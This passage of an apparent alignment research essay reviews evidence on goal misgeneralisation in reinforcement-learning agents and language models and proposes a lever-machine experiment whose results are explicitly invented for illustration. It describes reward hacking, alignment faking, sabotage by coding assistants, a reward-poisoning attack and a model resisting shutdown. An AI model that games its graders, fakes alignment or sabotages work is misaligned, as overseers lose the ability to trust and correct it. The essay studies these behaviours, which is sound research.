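Agents that had learned to value a feature in the first stage also still valued it after the second, even when the second goal lacked it. Leike's remedy of retraining a policy that has the wrong goal may therefore not remove that goal. But these agents had trained without distractors, so the second stage contained only the new goal, and nothing penalised the old preference. Retraining might well work better if it included the old object as an alternative that earned no reward.

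If both goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the new one remained weaker than it would otherwise have been. Brown and Young explain such effects with a simple model that never simulates the network. It represents what an agent values by a few numbers and adjusts them by gradient ascent, stage by stage, to raise

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent reaches its training goal, $h$ is the entropy of that outcome, and $\tau$ controls how imperfectly the agent learns. $J$ is highest at $p=1/(1+e^{-1/\tau})$, or 98% for $\tau=0.25$, and beyond that point nothing pushes $p$ higher. This suggests why old values block new ones. If crosses already attract the agent, it will reach a red cross nearly every time, and there is little left to gain from valuing red.

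Brown and Young report that the model predicts the agents' choices with high accuracy, including for types of training sequence it had not seen. This is progress on the question of inductive biases, which Hubinger and Shah had both left open, at least for coloured shapes in mazes. The agents were again not inner learners in any useful sense, because the goal object stayed the same throughout a stage, so an agent had nothing to learn within an episode.

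### A learner that follows the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition than Langosco and colleagues. They say a system's goal has misgeneralised if, in a new setting, the system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. A system counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require a goal inside the system.

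One of their examples bears on Sotala's argument that an outer algorithm soon corrects a drifting learner. An agent earned a reward of 1 for every tree it chopped, in a world where trees grow back faster when more are standing. It trained without resets. It got better at chopping, cleared nearly all the trees, and went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave enough standing. When the experimenters set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees died out for good. The outer algorithm was still running, but with no trees left, the agent could earn no reward to learn from.

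An agent that learns from others comes closest to combining a learner with a divergent goal. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind built it for a simulated landscape with coloured spheres (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). Each episode has a randomly chosen circuit through the spheres. The agent earns 1 for each sphere it enters in the right order, in either direction around the circuit. It loses 1 for entering a wrong sphere, and the order then restarts from that sphere. During training, a bot that knew the circuit was present for only parts of each episode.

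This agent is clearly an inner learner. It is a recurrent network with fixed weights at test time, and Bhoopchand and colleagues describe their approach as meta-learning, inspired by Duan's and Wang's designs. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown. It also remembered the route for a good while after the bot had gone.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent still followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far below a random policy, which would usually earn 0 or 1. Bhoopchand and colleagues had similarly seen an agent keep repeating a wrong route after the bot that demonstrated it had left. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent had learned something new within the episode, and it used that knowledge in a way the outer reward penalised.

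#### What the agent could have learned from its reward

Bhoopchand and colleagues gave the network the previous step's reward as an input, and Shah and colleagues note that the network could in principle have detected that it was visiting the wrong spheres.

The agent could have worked out much more than that. The tests used five spheres, which allow 12 circuits if we ignore direction, and only one circuit earns reward. Suppose the rewarded circuit is A–B–C–D–E–A, and a bad guide leads the agent from A to C, then E, then B. Each penalty means that the last two spheres visited are not neighbours on the rewarded circuit.

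| Move | Reward | Circuits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Enter A | +1 | 12 |
| A to C | −1 | 6 |
| C to E | −1 | 2 |
| E to B | −1 | 1 |

After three penalties, a player who knew the rules could work out the whole circuit and never lose another point.

Training gave the agent little reason to learn this skill. The bots it trained with were nearly perfect, so following them was nearly always right, and the reward added almost no information beyond the bot's route. The reward was similarly uninformative for gwern's network with a label for the rewarded arm.

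The agent could probably have learned to find the correct circuit on its own. In a simpler training run, with four spheres on a small flat field, it first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the bot's route, and finally to find the circuit by trial and error. Four spheres allow only three circuits, and one penalty is enough to identify the right one. Bhoopchand and colleagues were interested in imitation, so in later runs they kept the tasks hard enough that following the bot remained the better strategy, and the final agent could not solve the task alone.

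#### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

The agent's behavior fits two explanations. The more natural one is that its goal was to follow its partner. The other is that it wanted only reward and was certain that partners know the way. Suppose the second agent instead assigns a probability $q$ to having a bad partner, and expects a penalty at one sphere in ten with a good partner and at every sphere with a bad one. Each penalty then multiplies the odds of a bad partner by ten. Starting from $q=0.001$, three penalties raise the probability to about 50%, and five raise it to 99%. If $q=0$, no number of penalties changes it. Training with near-perfect experts is close to this last case.

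So the agent may have a fixed belief, like the diner who never tries the restaurant across the road, although unlike the diner, it received corrective evidence and ignored it. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on linked arms made a similar mistake. The cultural-transmission agent looks more purposeful because it navigates so well and loses so much reward, but either a wrong goal or a fixed belief could explain both.

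The case may not meet the definition of Shah and colleagues either. The agent could run and jump to any sphere, but the intended goal also required finding the right order without a reliable guide, which it couldn't do. It is an open question whether a little tuning would have taught it to. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with guides of varying quality, so that an agent learns whom to follow, but they did not try this.

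Two details from their paper complicate the case further. Besides the reward, training included a term for predicting where the partner was. Agents trained without that term treated the partner as background and scored about 0. The term did not reward following, but it directed the agent's attention to the partner independently of the outer reward. They also found a unit in the network that becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere brings a reward. This unit could be an inner reward for visiting spheres, or it could equally be a record of where the agent is. They didn't alter it to see whether the agent's choices would change.

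Despite these doubts, the case is valuable because nobody designed it to fail. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately built many of their other examples, so those examples provide little evidence of how often goals misgeneralise in practice.

### Language models and graders they don't see

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks. A program runs the model's code against tests, or another model scores its answer. As in Leike's few-shot example, the model usually doesn't receive the score while it works. Language models, which also adapt to their prompts, therefore resemble the human case more than the bandit networks do.

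An early example involves a prompt and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model responded with "What's 6?" before giving an answer. It had apparently inferred that it should always ask something first. A system with fixed weights had picked up the wrong aim from its context, much as Leike had imagined. But the outer process had trained Gopher to predict text, and a question is a plausible continuation of ten dialogues that all begin with one, so the model's behavior did not clearly depart from what its training had rewarded, even though it departed from what its users wanted.

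Their other example shows how hard it is to tell from a model's behaviour whether it learned the wrong goal or was rewarded for the wrong behaviour. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when that was harmful, because harmful questions were rare in training. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, and the model would then have done what the reward favoured. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

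Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examines more directly what happens when a model learns to pursue the score. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat automatic graders, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage work when acting as a coding assistant, though the coding graders had never scored any of these behaviors. Ordinary safety training in a chat format made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehavior persisted in tasks where it acted more independently.

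A model that tricks a grader gets what the outer optimiser selects for, so the cheating alone is no evidence for the stronger claim. The fault is in the reward, which fails to capture what the designers want. The sabotage is more relevant, since no grader had rewarded it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal and a badly generalised one can occur together, as seems to have happened here.

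The source of the wider misbehavior is much less clear. MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training with instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior no longer followed. The graders rewarded the same tricks in both versions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had been trained on a great deal of text about people who cheat and what else they do. Training would then have strengthened the whole character of a cheater when the model cheated against instructions, but not when it was only following an odd request.

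Goals learned from human writing are a serious confound when language models are used as evidence about inner learners. A language model starts reinforcement learning with a vast stock of these goals, such as revenge, survival and pleasing the boss, and training might only need to make one of them more prominent. Brown and Young also point out that developers intend some stages of training to shape a model's values directly, which adds another source of goals. If such a model resists being switched off, selection on tasks may have given it a reason to, or it may be imitating familiar stories about machines that do the same.

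Duan and Wang started the bandit and maze networks from random weights, with no human text, so any goal the networks acquired would have had to come from their training on tasks. A language model may instead have picked up its goals from human text. Those goals would be just as dangerous, but their possible origin in text makes the model a poor substitute for the missing meta-RL result. Researchers can't check whether the goals come from the text by leaving it out, because without it the model could not do the coding tasks at all.

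## An experiment that would test the stronger claim

A proper test of the stronger claim needs a network that starts from random weights, trains on no human text, and becomes an inner learner. It must then be put in a situation where its learning could serve either the outer reward or something else. Researchers have proposed parts of such a test since 2019 and have run some of them.

### Published proposals

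One of the experiments Evan Hubinger listed in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) uses what he calls a reward side-channel. An agent with a memory receives its last reward as part of its observation throughout training. At test time the experimenter alters this number and checks whether the agent keeps pursuing the original reward or switches to the altered one. Hubinger wanted to compare this agent with one that never sees its reward, and with one that sees in advance what each available action would earn.

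He wrote in the comments that if training has written the goal into the network, the agent should either keep optimising the original reward or do badly on both the original and the altered reward. If the goal instead refers to something in the environment, the agent should do badly on the original reward and well on the altered one.

The 2018 simulation in which Wang and colleagues falsified a network's prediction errors resembled this test. A security study comes closer. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) used a transformer that learns new bandits with its weights frozen. They had trained it to predict the best arm from records of play, rather than through reinforcement learning. Each bandit had five arms and lasted 500 pulls. An attacker program, also trained, altered the reward that the player saw on 40%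 of the pulls. The table gives the true reward each player lost, compared with always pulling the best arm, when it faced attackers trained against it.

| Player | Loss with true rewards shown | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| Transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer after further training under attack | 13.0 | 24.2 |

A player who picked arms at random would lose about 167, so the attacked transformer still learned something useful. Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best arm that trusts its data, lost even more than the transformer. The transformer's losses, which on Hubinger's reading might suggest that it was pursuing the number it saw, could therefore also come from trusting false data. The last row fits this explanation too, because after training among attackers the transformer largely discounted the false numbers, as one would expect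 of a player that uses them as evidence. A side-channel test therefore has the same weakness as the 2018 simulation, since an agent that merely trusts the number makes the same choices as one that pursues it.

Hubinger also proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives call for different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ran two versions of this experiment. Their maze with the cheese in the corner implements an idea of Hubinger's. Their keys and chests come from a proposal by Matthew Barnett, who compared them to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and which we still crave when they are plentiful. Both agents competently pursued the proxy. Hubinger had expected that this might require an optimiser built into one of the network's layers, but it happened in ordinary feedforward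 networks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built similar environments and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the reward diverged, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until the two diverged in about 10% of levels in the corner maze and in keys and chests. In a third environment, with the cheese on a dish, 1% was enough. These thresholds are useful for choosing the settings of a new experiment. But like the agents of Langosco and colleagues, these agents were not inner learners, because the team had replaced the borrowed design's memory with a feedforward layer.

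A third proposal was to give agents a way to raise their reward in the next episode and see whether population-based training makes them use it. The tests by Krueger and colleagues come close to this. Leike wrote in *What is inner alignment?* that some published suggestions could be promising, but he didn't know whether anyone had followed up on them. Several people have, but in the runs described here, either the agents learned nothing during the test or the experimenter falsified what they saw.

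### What a test has to secure

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) treats it as one question when trained models become optimisers, and as another what their objectives will be. A test of the stronger claim has to settle both for the same network. That gives six requirements:

1. The network is a generic one, without a part that its designers set aside for an inner reward. Otherwise the result would only repeat the simulations of evolved rewards.
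2. It learns tasks it has not met before, with its weights frozen.
3. The experimenters control how often the proxy accompanies the reward in training.
4. In the test, the proxy and the reward call for different actions.
5. A separate check shows that the network is still competent. An agent that has lost its way also earns little reward.
6. To get the proxy, the network has to learn a new means, and doing so costs it reward.

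The last requirement is decisive. Suppose an office worker buys coffee every morning at a café on the way to work. If the café closes and the worker still takes the same street, this is only a habit. If the worker finds another café across town and starts going there, even though it means arriving late every day, then the worker is using new knowledge to get coffee. The agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun is like the worker who keeps to the old street, because it repeats what it learned in training. The agent that follows a bad guide does learn a new route, but it does so by following the guide, the one method that had always worked before.

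It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it has learned something new within a task. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup wiped an agent's memory between episodes and, after the first episode, told it which task it was in. This agent could not learn from one episode to the next, yet on a bandit with only two possible tasks it averaged 9.5 out of 10, the same as the usual meta-RL agent. So the experiment needs a family of tasks large enough that a network can't succeed just by storing two responses and keeping track of which one to use.

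The new means must also lie within the range that training prepared the network to search. Alver and Precup also cite a simulated ant that learned to walk forwards but could not walk backwards, because no training task had required it. Finding a new means within that range seems feasible for networks of this kind. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a recurrent network trained without any built-in model chose informative interventions and used what it found to earn reward in new situations.

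### A machine with six levers

None of the experiments above meets all six requirements. The new design below combines parts of those experiments, and all its results are invented for illustration.

A machine has six levers, a tray and a bell. A recipe consists of two different levers pulled in a certain order, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 recipes. At any time one of them works: it drops a pellet into the tray and rings the bell. The other 29 do nothing. The outer reward is 1 for each pellet. Training runs as follows:

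1. The software picks a working recipe at random and clears the network's memory.
2. The network makes one attempt after another, each with two levers, and sees the tray and the bell after each.
3. At a random moment the software moves the pellet and the bell to another recipe, so the network has to search again.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, called a life here, the outer algorithm adjusts the weights by the pellets earned over the whole life.

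A perfect player finds the first recipe after 15.5 attempts on average. After the move, it fails once, rules out the old recipe, and then needs another 15 attempts on average. The network is an ordinary recurrent network that outputs only its choice of lever. Many outer algorithms also need an estimate of future reward, so a separate network provides one during training, and the experimenters discard that network afterwards.

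The working recipe can move from one pair of levers to another in 870 ways, and the experimenters hold back 87 of them for testing. Holding back whole recipes instead would be a mistake, because a well-trained network would learn that those recipes never work and so never try them. This would wrongly look like a failure to learn.

#### What varies

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Reward as an input | Hidden, visible |
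| Agreement between bell and pellet in training | 1.0, 0.99, 0.9 |
| Length of a life | 120, 480, 1,920 attempts |

These make 18 combinations. With 40 networks in each, all from different random starting weights, the experiment needs 720 networks.

When the reward is hidden, the network gets a small picture of the tray and a single input that is on when the bell rings. It must learn to recognise a pellet in the picture. When the reward is visible, the network also gets the reward as a number. It could ignore this number, which only repeats what the tray and the bell already show. The experimenters therefore blank out the picture and the bell input in a fifth of these networks' training lives, which forces the networks to learn from the number.

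Agreement, the proxy correlation in this design, is the share of lives in which the bell and the pellet belong to the same recipe. In the other lives they belong to different recipes from the start, so a network that pursued only the bell would get almost no reward. Its total reward would fall by about 1% at an agreement of 0.99 and by about 10% at 0.9. Judging by the thresholds Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported, ordinary training might not correct this behavior at 0.99 but probably would at 0.9.

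At an agreement of 1.0 with the reward hidden, every training life would have been the same if the experimenters had rewarded the bell instead, so a network that later follows the bell shows only an inductive bias. The networks trained at 0.99 and 0.9 are more informative because the outer reward in their training did distinguish the bell from the intended target.

The length of a life matters because of Sotala's argument about fast correction. The outer algorithm corrects the network only between lives, so a network with a life of 1,920 attempts makes 16 times as many decisions between corrections as one with a life of 120.

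#### The test

The experimenters freeze the weights. For the first half of a test life, one recipe gives both the pellet and the bell. Halfway through, they make one of three changes:

| Change | Old recipe now gives | New recipe gives | A network that pursues pellets | A network that pursues the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell moves | Pellet only | Bell only | Stays | Searches and switches |
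| Pellet moves | Bell only | Pellet only | Searches and switches | Stays |
| Both move | Nothing | Both | Searches and switches | Searches and switches |

The sixth requirement applies when the bell moves. To meet it, the network has to give up a recipe that still produces a pellet every time, try about 15 others and settle on one that never produces any. In a life of 120 attempts, this network gets one pellet in the second half, when repeating the old recipe would have produced 60.

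A network that stays put when only the bell moves may be pursuing pellets, or it may just be repeating what it was doing. Moving only the pellet distinguishes the two, because only a network that pursues pellets will then start to search. Moving both tests competence, since it resembles what happened in training. A network that fails this test has not learned to search properly, whatever its goal.

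### The measured quantity

Let $B$ be the share of the last 20 attempts that go to the new recipe after the bell has moved. $P$ is the same share after the pellet has moved, and $K$ after both have moved. A perfect searcher has tried every recipe by then, so each share could reach 1. The score for a network is

$$D=\frac{B-P}{K}$$

and only networks with $K$ of at least 0.8 count. Dividing by $K$ allows for lapses of skill. A score near +1 means that the network's new learning serves the bell, and a score near −1 that it serves the pellet.

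Suppose that a network has $B=0.72$, $P=0.09$ and $K=0.90$. Then

$$D=\frac{0.72-0.09}{0.90}=0.70$$

If these shares mean that the network switched completely in 72% of the lives and stayed in the others, it collected an average of $0.72\times 1+0.28\times 60\approx 17.5$ pellets per life after the bell moved. Staying every time would have earned 60. The network competently learned a new way to get something other than the reward, and it collected about 42.5 fewer pellets per life as a result.

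A score near 0 is ambiguous, so the experimenters should also publish $B$ and $P$. If both are close to 0, the network repeats whatever it did last. If both are high, it searches whenever something is missing and then settles on whatever is new, which wouldn't show a preference for the bell.

The network that scored 0.70 can still be described in two ways. Its goal might be the bell itself, or its goal might be reward, with the bell mistaken for a sign of it. When the reward is hidden, the difference has no practical effect, because the network never observes anything that could correct the mistake, and Leike's definition of inner misalignment covers both cases. When the reward is visible, the network receives a 0 after every ring, and the lives with the tray and bell blanked out showed that it can learn from this number. If it kept ringing the bell anyway, a mistaken belief would be a much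 less plausible explanation, though a belief that no evidence could change would produce the same behavior.

Each trained network should count as one observation. Testing one network over a thousand lives makes its score more precise but still samples only one training run, and the networks trained on the Harlow task showed how much runs can differ. If 12 of 40 competent networks score above 0.5, the estimated proportion is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%.

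### Restarting the outer algorithm

A second stage measures how quickly training removes a divergence. The experimenters make two copies of each network with a score above 0.5 and restart the outer algorithm. One copy trains on lives in which the bell and the pellet never coincide, and the other on lives in which they always do. The experimenters count the lives each copy needs before $D$ falls below 0.

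Suppose the original training took 200,000 lives, and the copy that sees the two diverge needs 4,000. Correction would then take 2% of the original training, which would favor Sotala's side. But how much the network did in the meantime would also matter a great deal. If a life has 120 attempts, 4,000 lives contain 480,000 attempts, and if it has 1,920, they contain 7.68 million. So if the outer algorithm needs equally many lives in both cases, the network with longer lives makes 16 times as many attempts before it is corrected.

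For the copy trained with the bell and the pellet in full agreement, following the bell loses no reward. The outer algorithm therefore has nothing to correct, and $D$ should stay roughly where it was. If $D$ fell anyway, something other than lost reward must favour the pellet.

A final test shows whether the corrected network has lost its old goal or only ranks it below another. The experimenters give the network a machine that rings a bell but never drops a pellet. If the network learns the recipe for the bell and keeps using it, the network still pursues the bell when nothing better is available. Brown and Young's agents kept earlier preferences in this way.

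### Changing the standard inside the network

Behavior alone leaves open whether the network contains an evaluation that experimenters could alter, which is the criterion for an inner objective. In this machine the place to look is fairly clear, because after every attempt the network either repeats the recipe or tries another. The experimenters could proceed as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict from the network's activity whether it will repeat its recipe. The direction that this probe finds is the candidate evaluation.
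2. Train further probes to read off which recipe the network tried, whether the bell rang and whether a pellet dropped.
3. In new lives, exchange the values of the evaluation: after a bell without a pellet, set it to its usual value for a failure, and after a pellet without a bell, to its usual value for a success.
4. Check that the other probes still give correct readings.
5. Repeat the procedure with random changes of the same size.

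If the evaluation is the network's standard of success, the network that scored 0.70 should now search for pellets about as skilfully as it searched for the bell, and its score should fall to about −0.70. The fourth step guards against accidentally changing one of the network's beliefs instead. A network that wrongly registered a bell after each pellet would also return to the pellets, but only because it was still seeking the bell.

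The intervention might instead ruin the search, so that $K$ collapses too. The preference for the bell would then be part of the search routine rather than a separate standard, which would count against an inner objective in the sense used here, even though the network would be just as bad at collecting pellets.

The outer algorithm's reward estimate would be easier to examine but a poor substitute, because it doesn't choose the moves and may be highest for something other than what the agent pursues, as in CoinRun.

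The experimenters should also save copies of each network during training and apply the probes to all of them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports results from a broadly similar internal measure in a language model trained by reinforcement learning on code. The measure began to rise about 40 training steps before the model started to cheat, and about 45 steps before its answers to questions unrelated to code became more misaligned. Across saved copies, it accounted for 77% of the variation in those answers. The order of events is suggestive, but something else in training could have driven both. If the experiment with the levers gave a similar result, the intervention would still be needed to show that the evaluation steers the network's behavior.

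### What each position predicts

The table turns the main positions in the debate into numerical predictions about competent networks. The people who hold these positions never committed to the numbers and might want to change them.

| Position | Reward hidden | Reward visible | Outer training resumes | Evaluation exchanged | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger claim: learners acquire divergent goals | $D$ well above 0 in many networks, also at 0.99 | Above 0 in some | Slow correction, or the bell keeps its attraction | Skilled search changes direction | $D$ near −1 in almost all networks at 0.99 and 0.9, for every length of life |
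| The results are only good policies for partly observed tasks | Near −1 at 0.9; no prediction at 1.0 | Near −1 at 0.99 and 0.9 | Return to the best policy | No prediction | Many networks above 0 at 0.9 after thorough training |
| The hidden reward makes the difference | Above 0 at 1.0 and perhaps 0.99 | Near −1 at every agreement | Fast correction if new rewards separate the two | No prediction | Similar scores with and without the reward as an input |
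| The outer algorithm soon corrects drift | Any score at 1.0; near −1 at 0.9 | The same | Below 0 within a small part of the original training | No prediction | $D$ above 0 long after lives with separate recipes begin |
| Learned reactions without an objective | $B$ and $P$ both low | The same | New reactions replace old ones | Search breaks down | Skilled search changes direction |

Another demonstration at an agreement of 1.0 would do the least to distinguish the positions, because almost every row is compatible with a high score there when the reward is hidden. The most useful comparison is between hidden and visible reward at an agreement of 0.99. If networks follow the bell only when the reward is hidden, the bandit and maze experiments left out the condition that matters. If they follow it equally often in both cases, the human analogy is somewhat stronger, because the divergence would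 not depend on the most obvious difference between the brain and a bandit network.

The second row needs careful interpretation because a network that follows the bell at 0.99 may earn 99% of the best possible reward. Rohin Shah's argument assumes that training comes close to the best policy, so he could reasonably call this ordinary imperfect training. The network would still be a learner with a divergent goal. Real training never reaches the optimum, so knowing that a perfect outer algorithm would have avoided this goal is only limited reassurance.

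### Objections

**One objection is that the experimenters plant the proxy.** Because they do, the experiment can't show how often such proxies arise in ordinary training. But planting a bell isn't the same as planting a search for it. At an agreement of 0.99, no training life rewards a network for leaving a recipe that gives pellets, so a network that does so has acquired in training a tendency that no one asked for. The objection is strongest at an agreement of 1.0, where the bell was as good a goal as the pellet.

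One variation would weaken it further by giving the machine ten signals instead of one, such as lights, tones and vibrations, which accompany the pellet at different rates between 0.5 and 0.99. The experimenters would then supply the candidates without favouring one. They could record whether a network follows any of the signals and whether the rates predict the outcome. It would be surprising and informative if networks often followed a signal that had been right only 80% of the time when a better one was available.

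**The agents are too weak.** A network that pulls levers has no model of its own training, can't deceive anyone and can do little planning. The experiment can therefore test only the first step of the worry, whether a learner's learning can come to serve something other than the reward. If that doesn't happen in small networks, it could still happen in large ones. But the squirrel with its bonus for cracking nuts suggests that more capable learners might diverge less, so it isn't obvious which way the result would change with scale.

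The same design could test stronger systems. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training a language model over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then evaluating it on unseen games such as Mastermind and a maze. Someone could add a harmless signal that accompanies winning and later separate the two. However, a language model has already learned about bells, prizes and winning from text. Using nonsense words for everything in the game would remove some of those associations, but not the general idea that one is supposed to win. It would make sense to run the lever experiment first, then test larger networks trained from random weights, and test language models last.

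**A null result would prove little if the test could not have detected a divergent goal.** The experimenters can check this by training some networks with the bell as the outer reward, in lives where the bell and the pellet are separated. These networks should score near +1. If they did not, the measure would be faulty and a null result would mean nothing. For keys and chests, Barnett suggested a similar check that compares the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one built to collect keys and the other to open chests.

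If the measure works, a null result limits how common divergence can be under these conditions. If none of 40 competent networks follows the bell, the true share is probably below 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 networks, again with no cases. Someone who expected 30% of such learners to diverge should change their mind about learners of this kind after seeing 0 in 40, since that result would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance if they were right. If they had expected 2%, the chance would have been 45%, and they would have little reason to change their mind. A risk that small matters only when the system is powerful or people train a great many of them.
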